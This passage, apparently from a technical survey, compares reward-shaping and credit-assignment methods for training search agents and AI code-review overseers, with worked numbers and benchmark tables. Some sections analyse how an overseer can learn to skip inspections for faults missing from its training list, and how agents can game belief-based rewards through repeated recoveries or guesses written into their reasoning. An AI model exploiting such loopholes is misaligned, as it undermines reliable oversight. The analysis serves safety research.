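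Kriz and colleagues did not reuse the model trained on animals for MediQ. They trained a new one on a medical version of Twenty Questions, with 50 diseases each from dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology. In the test, the trained and untrained models each asked five questions. For both, GPT-5 played the patient and a separate GPT-5 chose the diagnosis from the conversation.

| Cases | Number | Untrained, accuracy ± standard error | Trained, accuracy ± standard error |
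|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, diagnoses not on the training list | 95 | 90.5% ± 3.0 | 94.7% ± 2.3 |
| Specialties not in training | 92 | 84.8% ± 3.8 | 90.2% ± 3.1 |

These gains amount to four more correct diagnoses out of 95 and five more out of 92. If the two models' results are treated as independent samples, each gain is only about 1.1 times its standard error. Both models were tested on the same cases, so a paired comparison could be more precise, depending on how many diagnoses got better and how many got worse. GPT-5 also gave the correct answer a higher probability on average in both groups, which is mild further evidence of better questioning. But the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

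### Faults that nobody listed

AR-BED failed most clearly when its training list was deliberately incomplete. Kriz and colleagues trained one model with 100 mammals and another with 100 animals of all kinds, and told both that the category was "Animals". They then tested the models on 25 mammals and 25 other animals that neither had trained on. The mammal-trained model did much worse on the non-mammals than a model given no training, and it did worse on the mammals than the animal-trained model. On the usual set of animal games, the mammal-trained model solved 16.7%, compared with 41.3% for the animal-trained model.

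This happens because the reward depends on which animals are on the list. If the list contains only the horse, cow, dog and cat, the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is yes for every animal, so the question earns 0 bits, while "Is it a cat?" earns 0.81. With all eight animals on the list, the mammal question earns 1 bit and the cat question 0.54. Training with the shorter list therefore teaches the model to skip the question that would have shown that the right animal was missing.

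An overseer could acquire the same habit. Suppose the faults listed in its training for a payment program are rounding errors, wrong currencies and duplicate charges, but the actual fault is that the program writes passwords to a log file. The log would look the same under every listed fault, so opening it earns zero reward. If each inspection also carries a small penalty, training will discourage the overseer from opening the log.

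An incomplete list of faults can also make an explicit Bayesian calculation overconfident. Suppose two listed faults are equally likely, and a test gives a result that had a 1% chance under the first and a 0.1% chance under the second. The posterior for the first is 91%, although the result was unlikely under both. Adding a third hypothesis, "something else", can help. If it has a prior of 10% and gives the result a 50% chance, its probability rises to 91%. But there is little basis for choosing that 50%, because the fault is unknown.

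Statisticians have developed more cautious methods for imperfect models. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) choose experiments that remain informative in the worst case, assuming that reality differs from the model by no more than a set amount. Their updating rule raises each likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, which weakens the effect of the evidence. With α = 0.5, the first fault's posterior in the two-fault example falls from 91% to 76%. The rule cannot add a fault that is missing from the list, because a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero.

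Hedman and colleagues point out that a trained policy relies on its model twice, to simulate the training episodes and to score them. They therefore retrain the policy partway through an experiment, using the data collected so far. This helps when real results differ from the simulated ones, although the new policy is still limited to the original hypotheses.

BED-LLM can produce new hypotheses at every turn, so its list is limited only by what the language model can generate. Producing them makes each game slow, and the small model's own hypotheses gave worse results than a fixed list with GPT-5's estimates. Developers who use a fixed list can at least measure, before relying on the overseer, whether training makes it more likely to miss faults that aren't on the list. They can leave some known kinds of fault off the training list and see whether the trained overseer finds them less often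 than an untrained one does, as Kriz and colleagues did with the non-mammals.

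## Search agents paid by the change in probability of the right answer

AR-BED scores a question by averaging over a fixed list of animals, but nobody can list every possible answer to an ordinary research question. A search agent is a language model that receives a research question, sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and writes an answer. Its searches correspond to an overseer's inspections, and its answer corresponds to the overseer's verdict. For each question, the training data include only the correct answer.

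*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses that one answer to reward every search. Its method, IGPO, rewards each turn by how much the search result changes the model's probability of giving the correct answer.

### Measuring the change

To take a measurement, the trainer cuts the recorded episode off after a search result. It then adds a fixed sentence, "Now there's enough information to answer", followed by the correct answer. The model writes nothing at this point. The trainer only reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of the correct answer. For an answer *a* with *L* tokens, the belief after turn *t* is

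$$p_t=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\pi(a_j\mid q,\,o_{\le t},\,a_{<j})\Big),$$

where *q* is the question and *o*<sub>≤*t*</sub> is everything in the episode so far. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the belief is √0.36 = 0.6.

Later papers disagree about how IGPO calculates its reward from these beliefs. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as the change in probability, *p*<sub>*t*</sub> − *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. *IG-Search* (2026) describes it as the change in log-probability, log *p*<sub>*t*</sub> − log *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. Each description fits a different version of the method. Wang and colleagues used probabilities in their first version, from October 2025, and log-probabilities for the main results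 they published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

Suppose the probability of the correct answer starts at 0.05 and goes to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.60 over three searches. With natural logarithms, the rewards are:

| Search | Probability before | Probability after | Reward, probability form | Reward, log form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | +0.45 | +1.39 |
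| Total | 0.05 | 0.60 | +0.55 | +2.48 |

The first and last searches each multiplied the probability by four, so the log form rewards them equally. The probability form gives the last search three times as much as the first. The log form therefore gives more credit to early searches, which often make a very unlikely answer somewhat less unlikely. It is also more sensitive to noise, because a change from 0.001 to 0.004 also gets a reward of 1.39.

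*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to show what the log form measures. If *y* is the result of a search and *a* is the correct answer, then

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid q,y)}{p(a\mid q)}=\log\frac{p(y\mid a,q)}{p(y\mid q)}.$$

A result earns a high reward if it is much more likely given the correct answer than in general. The reward is the realized information gain that Kriz and colleagues compared with expected gain in Twenty Questions. IGPO divides this gain by the number of tokens in the answer. The equation assumes that the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which a language model does only roughly.

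### When every attempt gets the same score

When every attempt in a GRPO group gets the same score, the group gives no training signal. Wang and colleagues found many such groups in their GRPO training, especially with a smaller model. IGPO can still learn from a group in which every attempt fails, if some attempts come closer to the answer than others.

In one failed episode, the agent had to say which of two films had the younger director. It first searched for the films' release dates, which earned −0.80, and then for the directors' birth years, which earned +0.42. It answered incorrectly because it took the man born earlier to be the younger one. An outcome reward would have given both searches the same score.

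Identical scores can also stop training altogether. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to pick documents from a small collection and answer questions from them. The reward for an answer was its F1 score, which here measures how many words it shares with the correct answer. Output in the wrong format scored −2. Dou compared plain GRPO with CIGPO, a variant of IGPO:

| Training step | GRPO, F1 | GRPO, wrong format | CIGPO, F1 | CIGPO, wrong format |
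|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% | 0.429 | 31.5% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% | 0.432 | 4.4% |
| 150 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.471 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.518 | 12.3% |

By the end of GRPO training, every attempt scored −2, so every advantage was zero and the model, which was writing gibberish, could not recover. The zero advantages explain why GRPO stayed stuck, but not why format errors rose from 21% to 90% while many groups still had mixed scores. Memory limits restricted Dou to two attempts per group, so a group tied whenever both answers were badly formatted. With 16 attempts, a single valid answer would have broken the tie. Dou ran each method only once.

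Rewards for single turns can prevent this collapse but probably cannot reverse it. By step 150, the GRPO model had stopped opening documents, so there were no turns left to reward. An overseer that never inspects anything would have the same problem. But if some attempts run a test, a belief reward can score them differently from the others even when all the verdicts are wrong.

### IGPO's results

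Wang and colleagues trained models to answer questions with Google search, using at most ten turns per episode. They tested them on seven question-answering datasets, three of which they had not used in training. Average F1, out of 100, was:

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Change in belief only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

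The combination did far better than either reward alone, and the smaller model gained the most. The best earlier search agent in the comparison, DeepResearcher, scored 53.9, but the researchers copied that figure from the DeepResearcher paper. The comparison with GRPO is more reliable because they ran both methods with the same settings.

Using log-probabilities instead of probabilities mattered much less than having turn rewards at all. The first version of IGPO, which used probabilities and normalized all rewards together, scored 58.7 with the larger model. Normalizing the turn rewards separately from the answer reward raised this to 59.4, and switching to log-probabilities raised it to 60.2.

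Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agents' correct answers rested on evidence. They took questions that both the IGPO and the GRPO agent had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer each answer from the remaining reasoning. For agents built on the larger model, Gemini inferred the answer from 92.0% of the IGPO records and 89.0% of the GRPO records, a small difference. The test is also useful for overseers, because a person may need to check how an overseer reached its verdict.

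IGPO's extra measurements added less than 0.02% to the time of a training step because they cover only the correct answer and the result that actually came back. BED-LLM, by contrast, needs hundreds of estimated answers before each question.

The theoretical argument for IGPO is weaker than the experiments. It shows, under an assumed link between rewards and lost information, that higher turn rewards reduce a lower bound on the error rate. But the error rate can stay the same when its lower bound falls.

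### Why the total depends only on the first and last beliefs

As with the gains in Twenty Questions, the beliefs in between cancel over an episode with *n* searches:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\log p_t-\log p_{t-1})=\log p_n-\log p_0.$$

In the three-search example, the total is log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48. Every attempt at a question starts from the same belief, so before normalization the total depends only on the final belief. An agent can't raise the total by losing confidence and then regaining it.

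Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe to add rewards of this kind. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds an extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Their theorem states that the best policies with the extra reward are exactly the best policies without it. Any other form of extra reward will, in some task, make the agent prefer a policy that is worse by the original reward. Brown University (2024) gives the intuition in its lecture slides: without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero. Otherwise the agent could profit by going round and round.

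If γ is 1 and the potential is zero after the episode ends, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. That total doesn't depend on the policy, so the extra rewards affect only when the agent gets feedback. This technique is called potential-based reward shaping.

IGPO looks like an example of it, with log *p* as the potential, but it doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem, partly because it never resets the potential at the end. In the probability form, a reset would subtract 0.60 when the agent answers. The agent in the example would then have a total of 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, the same as an agent whose searches found nothing. Without the reset, IGPO rewards the agent for its final confidence in the correct answer as well as for the answer itself. An agent with high confidence in the correct answer usually gives that answer. But a search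 that raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.95 earns a reward even if the agent would have given the same answer without it, much as information gain credits a test that never changes the verdict.

The theorem also no longer holds once the rewards are normalized. IGPO subtracts the group's average turn reward from each turn's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.5, subtracting it reduces the total for the three searches in the example from 2.48 to 0.98. A fourth search that raised the log-probability by 0.2 would be left with −0.3, so the agent has a reason to skip a search that would help a little. If the average were negative, even a search that left the log-probability unchanged would get a positive reward.

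The theorem also assumes a fixed potential, whereas IGPO's potential comes from the model being trained and changes as the model learns. Suppose the model memorizes an answer, so that its probability before any search rises from 0.05 to 0.90. The maximum total reward for the three searches then falls from log(1/0.05) = 3.00 to log(1/0.90) = 0.11, even though the searches are no worse than before.

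### A frozen scorer and comparisons within a turn

CIGPO fixes the problem of shifting beliefs by measuring them with a frozen copy of the starting model, the same reference model that GRPO already uses. If *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>*t*</sub> are the documents the agent has read, the reward for reading *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is

$$r_t=\log p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_t)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_{t-1}).$$

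With CIGPO, the same documents in the same order always earn the same reward. IGPO's measurement includes the agent's written reasoning, so an agent that happens to write down the right guess can raise its score without finding any new evidence. CIGPO prevents this because its frozen model sees only the question and the documents.

CIGPO still normalizes its rewards and has no reset, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. Dou also didn't test the frozen scorer separately from the other changes, which included gradually increasing the weight of the turn rewards. Between steps 100 and 200, F1 rose from 0.432 to 0.518, but the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 24.2% to 15.0%.

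*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) follows the shaping theorem more closely. It uses a separate teacher model to measure the probability of the correct answer, then turns that probability into rewards using potential-based shaping. With a 7-billion-parameter model, exact-match scores were on average 11.8% higher than after PPO training, and F1 was 13.6% higher.

A²TGPO addresses a different problem with IGPO, which compares early searches with late ones. The first search usually brings the largest gain because the agent starts with no evidence. Suppose four attempts have gains of 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 on their first search, and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on their second. The average of all eight is 0.65, so the worst first search scores +0.15 and the best second search scores −0.15. A²TGPO compares each search only with the average for the same turn across attempts, which is 1.1 for first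 searches and 0.2 for second searches. The worst first search now scores −0.3 and the best second search scores +0.3.

This works best early in an episode, while the attempts are still alike. Chen and colleagues measured the similarity between the contexts of different attempts at the same question and found that it fell from 0.86 at the first turn to 0.42 at the fifth. If only one attempt reaches a given turn, there is nothing to compare it with, so A²TGPO sets that turn's gain to zero.

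Like IGPO, A²TGPO adds the later gains in an episode to each search's own gain, so that early searches get credit for what they make possible. Because a sum of four independent gains varies about twice as much as a single gain, A²TGPO divides each sum by the square root of the number of gains in it. It also loosens the limit on how far one update can move the policy for turns with high gains and tightens it for turns with low gains.

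Chen and colleagues tested three models on questions that need several pieces of evidence. The scores are percentages of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.02 | 46.76 | 43.19 |
| IGPO | 44.88 | 47.07 | 43.43 |
| A²TGPO | 48.06 | 48.85 | 45.75 |

On Qwen3-4B, comparing within turns raised IGPO's score by 1.39 points. Adding the square-root correction raised it by another 0.44, and adding the adjustable limit raised it by another 1.35. With the within-turn comparison alone, IGPO scored only slightly higher than GRPO, and most of A²TGPO's lead over GRPO came from the adjustable limit.

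In these tests, IGPO itself was barely better than GRPO on two models and worse on the third. Wang and colleagues had reported a gain of 6.8 points for the first version of IGPO, the version Chen and colleagues describe. The two teams used different search engines and accuracy measures, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that IGPO's advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

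### Rewarding only the rises in belief

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, applied a similar reward to Twenty Questions, in a method called ΔBelief-RL. After each answer, they measure the probability *b*<sub>*t*</sub> that the questioner assigns to the secret word. The reward for a question is

$$r_t=r_{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\max\Big(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\Big)+r_{\text{penalty}}.$$

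The first term is the result of the whole game, and the last discourages long games, repeated questions and bad formatting. Unlike AR-BED, the method doesn't need a list of possible words or an estimate of the answer to the question for each one.

They first checked whether they could use the belief signal to pick good questions. At each turn, a model wrote eight candidate questions, and they asked the one whose answer most raised the model's belief in the secret word. This increased the success rate for every model they tried. Choosing questions this way requires knowing the secret word, so it works only as a check on the training signal.

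After training, they compared ΔBelief-RL with a version of GRPO that gives each whole game a single score:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | ΔBelief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters and did not receive this training, won 14.4% of the same games. The skill also carried over to other tasks. The larger trained model beat its GRPO counterpart by 28.5 percentage points in a murder mystery, where it had to question a source and name the culprit, and by 11.1 points in a customer service task.

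Training worked best with the weight λ at 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 or above. It also helped to ignore decreases in belief. When Auzina and colleagues let the reward go below zero, large negative values could outweigh the reward for winning and make training unstable.

But when falls in belief are ignored, the rewards no longer sum to zero if belief falls and then returns to its earlier value. In the three-search example, the clipped log rewards are 1.39, 0 and 1.39, which add up to 2.77, more than the true change of 2.48. An agent whose belief kept moving between 0.20 and 0.15 would earn 0.29 every time it recovered. Ng and colleagues describe a similar fault in a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it earned rewards for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away. With λ at 0.1, each recovery would earn only 0.029, which the penalty for extra turns can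 cancel out. Games got shorter during ΔBelief-RL training, and the model repeated itself less. An overseer with a large budget and no penalty for inspections would gain more by exploiting these repeated recoveries.

### When a good search loses reward

All these methods base the reward on the result a search happens to return, so a sensible search can lose reward because its result was misleading. One of IGPO's training questions was "Who is the author of Childhood?", and the answer on file was Leo Tolstoy. The agent's search also turned up a memoir called *Childhood* by Nathalie Sarraute, who is an equally good answer to such a vague question, and the turn received a reward of −0.81. IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6% of the test questions, and Wang and colleagues blame ambiguous questions like this one for most of these cases.

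A search can receive a negative reward even when the question is clear. In another episode, the agent had to find the birthday of a noblewoman's mother. It first looked up the noblewoman and found accurate information about her, including her own birthday. That search received a reward of −0.39, perhaps because the result made the model more likely to give the wrong date. In the next two searches, the agent identified the mother and found her birthday, receiving rewards of 0.45 and 0.78, and it then answered correctly.

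The same thing would happen to an overseer that runs Test A from the code review example. If a change is bad and the test flags it, the probability of the correct verdict, "bad", rises from 10% to 47%, and the reward for running the test is 1.55. If the test misses the fault, the probability falls to 2.4% and the reward is −1.42. Averaged over all changes, the reward is 0.113 nats, or 0.163 bits, which is the test's expected information gain. But a GRPO group doesn't average over changes, because every attempt in it reviews the same one. If the test misses the fault every time, the attempts that ran it all get 1.42 less than those that skipped it, and this penalty is offset only over many different changes.

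Another problem is that some evidence becomes useful only later. In the example of two files that may use metres or feet, the first file leaves the chance of a bad change at 50%, so opening it earns nothing. Opening the second file shows whether the change is bad and earns log 2 = 0.69. CIGPO gives the first file no share of this reward, while IGPO does because it adds later rewards to earlier turns. But IGPO would give the same credit to an irrelevant file opened before the second one, so part of the original credit assignment problem returns.

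*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) passes credit back more selectively. Its agent receives a reward when it writes down each fact it has found, and a fixed share of that reward goes to the search that produced the fact. If the reward is 0.4 and the share is 75%, the search gets 0.3 and the writing step keeps 0.1. This requires a record of which search produced each fact. An overseer could keep such a record by noting the file behind each of its findings.

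*InfoPO* rewards a turn if the agent's next action differs from the one it would have taken with the turn's result hidden. This could reward an overseer for opening a configuration file that shows which module to inspect. But a misleading result can also change the agent's next action, so InfoPO combines this signal with a reward for completing the task.

The accuracy of the scores also depends on how well the model interprets the evidence. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) tested how often a rise in the model's belief in the right answer predicted a correct final answer, and a fall a wrong one. The prediction held for 82.2% of first searches and 70.0% of later ones, where many small changes were noise. When the researchers used this signal at full strength from the start of training, the agent began to search less, and its episodes shortened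 from 6.06 turns to 5.29 within 40 steps. Phasing the signal in gradually kept them at 5.78 turns.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) has a second model write an answer after each search and rewards the search for the change in the answer's score, rather than the change in the probability of the correct answer. Writing these answers takes more computation than calculating the probability. The reward also still depends on the second model understanding the evidence. If an overseer opens the file that contains a bug but the scoring model fails to identify the bug, neither method will reward the overseer for finding the file.

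## Crediting searches by comparing alternatives, and a controlled test

A trainer can credit a search by comparing how often the agent succeeds after that search with how often it succeeds after doing something else. This takes only the score at the end of each episode, so the trainer doesn't need to measure the model's belief in the right answer.

Let *h* be the history of an episode so far and *u* the next step. *V*(*h*) is the average final score from *h* under the current policy, and *Q*(*h*, *u*) is the average if the agent takes step *u* and then carries on as usual. The credit for the step is

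$$A(h,u)=Q(h,u)-V(h).$$

Nobody knows these averages in advance, so the trainer has to estimate them. It can replay the episode several times from *h*, find other episodes that passed through the same state, or train a second network to predict the final score.

### Replaying from the same point

Suppose an overseer has read a change description and one file, and could now search the code for other callers of a function. The trainer runs four continuations that begin with this search and four that begin with something else. Three of the four with the search reach the right verdict, compared with one of the four without it, so the search gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the baseline is instead the average of all eight, as in the formula, the search scores +0.25 and the alternatives score −0.25.

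Eight continuations say little about the true difference. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{4}+\frac{0.25\times0.75}{4}}\approx0.31,$$

so a rough 95% range runs from −0.1 to the maximum of 1. If the search made no difference and four of the eight continuations succeeded, chance alone would put at least three of the successes on the side with the search 24% of the time. Smaller effects need far more data. To put a rise from 45% to 55% two standard errors above zero, the trainer would need about 200 continuations on each side.

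Training can average out this noise over many cases, but every continuation requires more inspections. Replaying a ten-inspection episode eight times from each of its ten decision points would take 440 inspections, compared with 80 for an ordinary GRPO group of eight episodes. Researchers first used branching on written reasoning, which can be replayed without tools. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) lists several such methods, including VinePPO, which runs several continuations from intermediate points, and TreeRL, which branches where the model is most uncertain about its next word.

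*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapted branching to search agents and limited the computation by branching at only a few random points. Its method, Tree-GRPO, first runs *M* complete episodes, each of which becomes the trunk of a tree. In each of *L* rounds, it picks *N* random steps in every tree and continues from each to a new ending. A new branch starts halfway through an episode on average, so it takes about half as much computation as a full episode. The trainer therefore gets *M*(1 + *LN*) episodes for about the computation of *M*(1 + *LN*/2) full ones. With two trees, two branches per tree and one round, that is six episodes for about the computation of four.

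Each episode's advantage is the sum of two GRPO advantages, one relative to its own tree and one relative to all the trees. Suppose a tree has three episodes that split after the second inspection, and only one succeeds. Their advantages within the tree are +1.15, −0.58 and −0.58. All three episodes share the first two inspections, so those inspections receive all three advantages, which roughly cancel. Each step after the split receives only its own episode's advantage. But Tree-GRPO doesn't require a new branch to differ from the old one. If both branches make the same search next, the comparison credits or blames that search for differences that arose later.

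On questions that need several pieces of evidence, the share of exactly correct answers rose most for small models:

| Model | GRPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 11.3 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 26.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 36.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 41.8 | 45.3 |

Part of the gain comes from having more episodes. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, drawing episodes from trees raised the score from 31.8 to 33.8 even when all episodes were compared in one group, as in GRPO. Adding the comparison within trees raised it to 36.8. When that comparison was used alone, training collapsed with only two extra branches per tree, as expected from the standard error above. With six extra branches per tree, it worked alone and scored 34.6.

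### Choosing where to branch

Random branching uses much of its compute at points where the choice of step matters little. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) instead branches at apparent mistakes. Like IGPO, it measures how much each turn changes the log-probability of the correct answer, and it looks for turns where that log-probability fell sharply. It returns to the point just before such a turn, tries two new steps, and measures the same change for each. It then chooses one of the two at random, favouring the step that left the correct answer more likely, and continues only that one to the end. The original continuation stays in the tree for comparison.

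One of their training questions asked which team the basketball player Juwan Howard beat to win his first NBA Finals. After three searches, the agent knew that he had won with Miami in 2012 but had not found the opponent. In one continuation, the agent immediately answered the San Antonio Spurs, which was wrong. In the other, it searched for Miami's 2012 opponent and correctly answered the Oklahoma City Thunder. The two continuations are identical up to the decision to stop or keep searching, so the method credits the difference in their scores to that decision. An overseer deciding whether it has seen enough to give a verdict needs the same kind of comparison.

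Favouring promising steps makes the point before them look better than it is, because the ordinary policy would choose those steps less often. TreeHCA corrects for this when it passes scores back up the tree. If ρ<sub>*c*</sub> is the factor by which continuation *c* changed the probability of the correct answer, its weight is

$$w_c=\frac{1/\rho_c}{\sum_{c'}1/\rho_{c'}}.$$

Suppose the policy would make two searches equally often, but one raises the probability of the correct answer three times as much as the other. TreeHCA selects the more useful search three times out of four, then gives it a weight of 1/4 and the other a weight of 3/4. This is the same principle as weighting tax audits by their chance of selection. The weighting is only approximate here because the tree also contains original continuations that this rule did not select.

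Beliefs matter less in TreeHCA than in IGPO. If Test A misses a fault and the probability of the right verdict falls, IGPO penalizes the test directly. TreeHCA would go back and try something else, then assign credit based on the final verdicts, though the weights still depend on beliefs. So in TreeHCA, a misleading belief mostly wastes computation.

With Qwen3-8B, TreeHCA answered 50.3% of multi-step questions correctly, against 48.6% for the best competing method and 48.0% for GRPO. TreeHCA's standard deviation over three training runs was 1.3 points, and the figures for the other two methods came from an earlier paper. Training took 36.2 hours on eight H200 processors, about 11% longer than another tree method that Mukherjee and colleagues ran themselves. In a test on one dataset with Qwen3-4B, branching at apparent mistakes scored 51.8, branching where the model was uncertain scored 51.2,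 and random branching scored 49.0. Each score came from a single run, and repeated runs of the full method on that dataset varied by 2.3 points, so the test doesn't show which rule is best.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do nearly the opposite in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*. They put more branches where the right answer has become more likely, because they found that its probability rises much more in successful episodes than in failed ones. This produces more successes to learn from, but fewer comparisons at the places where an agent went wrong.

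All these methods need to return to an earlier point in the run. For a search agent with a fixed collection of documents, copying the transcript is enough. A code overseer would also need to restore the files and any running programs, and an overseer working on a live computer may not be able to go back at all.

### Matching states across episodes

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which avoids replays by using states that recur across episodes. GiGPO runs a group of episodes from the same start and finds every state that occurs more than once. For each such state, it compares the actions taken there by their discounted return, which is the sum of later rewards, each multiplied by γ for every step of delay. A step's advantage is its return minus the average for that state, optionally divided by the standard deviation.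 GiGPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole episode.

One of their examples comes from WebShop, a simulated shopping site. An agent on a page of search results clicked the wrong item, went back, clicked the right one and succeeded. In another episode, the agent clicked "Next Page" on the same results and failed. Suppose a purchase pays 10, follows the right click immediately, and γ is 0.95. The returns and advantages, without the division, are then:

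| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Click the right item | 9.50 | +3.48 |
| Click the wrong item, then recover | 8.57 | +2.55 |
| Click "Next Page" | 0 | −6.02 |

GiGPO ranks the actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets most of the credit that the right one gets, because the agent later recovered. An overseer that opened an irrelevant file before finding the bug would likewise get credit for opening that file.

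The matching adds 0.54 seconds to a 363-second training round. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, more than 65% of the states recurred. Averaged over three runs, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate was 77.6% with GRPO and 90.2% with GiGPO on ALFWorld, and 66.1% and 75.2% on WebShop.

An overseer's states are harder to match. If a state includes everything the overseer has read, two reviews will rarely share a state after the first few inspections. If it includes only the file now open, it leaves out what the overseer already knows. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that matched states can hide different amounts of earlier progress. For example, two overseers may be reading the same configuration file, but only one has found the bug. That overseer will reach the right verdict whatever it opens next, so if it opens the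 licence file, that choice gets credit. Where no states match, GiGPO becomes GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones, which finds more matches but makes such misplaced credit more likely.

### Predicting the final score

PPO's second network, called a critic, can predict the final score from the middle of an episode. It needs neither replays nor repeated states, because it learns from many different episodes what usually happens next. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, adapted the idea to agents that take many turns. The credit for turn *k* starts from the change in the critic's prediction and then adds a share of later changes:

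$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(h_{k+1})-V(h_k),\qquad A_k=\delta_k+\gamma\lambda A_{k+1}.$$

The setting λ decides how much of what happens later counts towards the turn.

The overseer in the code review example loses 10 hours by accepting a bad change and 2 by rejecting a good one. If it usually accepts changes without inspecting them, an accurate critic predicts a score of −1 at the start. Only 20 of every 830 changes that pass Test A are bad, so the prediction rises to −0.24 when the test finds nothing. With γ at 1 and λ at 0, the overseer then gets +0.76 for running the test. It gets this even when the test missed a fault, because the critic doesn't have access to the ground truth. The loss from the bad change counts against the decision to accept it.

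If Test A flags the change, the overseer should reject it, for an expected score of −1.06, and the test's credit is −0.06. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the average credit is 0.83 × 0.76 − 0.17 × 0.06 = 0.62, which is the value of information calculated earlier for Test A. The two match only if the overseer uses the result. If it accepted flagged changes as well, the expected score after a flag would be −4.71 and the average credit would be 0.

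An accurate critic would therefore remove much of the luck that affects both outcome rewards and belief rewards. But few critics are accurate early in training, so trainers usually set λ close to 1 to rely less on the critic's predictions. Chen and colleagues use 0.95 for both γ and λ at the level of turns. With those settings, a test that missed the fault would get about −8, because most of the loss from accepting the change is credited to it.

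VETTA's critic makes one prediction before each turn and another before each token. The turn's advantage sets the average credit for the whole response. The token advantages, after subtracting their average, redistribute credit within the response without changing that average. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, this combination succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 55.0% for adding the two advantages together. A smaller critic, using only the first two of the language model's 28 layers, reduced the critic's computing time per training step on ALFWorld from 152 seconds to 20, and the policy did better than with the full-size critic.

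With 7-billion-parameter models, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop, compared with 90.2% and 75.2% for GiGPO. A simpler critic that predicts only once per turn reached 94.3% on ALFWorld, so most of VETTA's lead over GiGPO on that benchmark doesn't depend on the token predictions. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests three times but not the training, so the differences could partly be due to a lucky training run. They also didn't test VETTA on search questions.

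### Four methods under the same conditions

Each of these methods beat plain GRPO in its own paper, but the papers used different models, documents and tool formats. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares plain outcome reward, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO using the same code and the same 9,000 training questions. It does not include TreeHCA and VETTA, which appeared later. The agents could search up to four times per question and were tested on 4,125 questions from five datasets.

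The five settings combined three models with two formats for writing a search request. The Hermes format uses structured JSON, which the two instruction-trained models had already learned, while the simpler tag format puts the query between a pair of tags. The scores are average percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Model and format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
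| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | **49.49** | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | **45.20** | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.40 | **45.44** | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | **41.26** |
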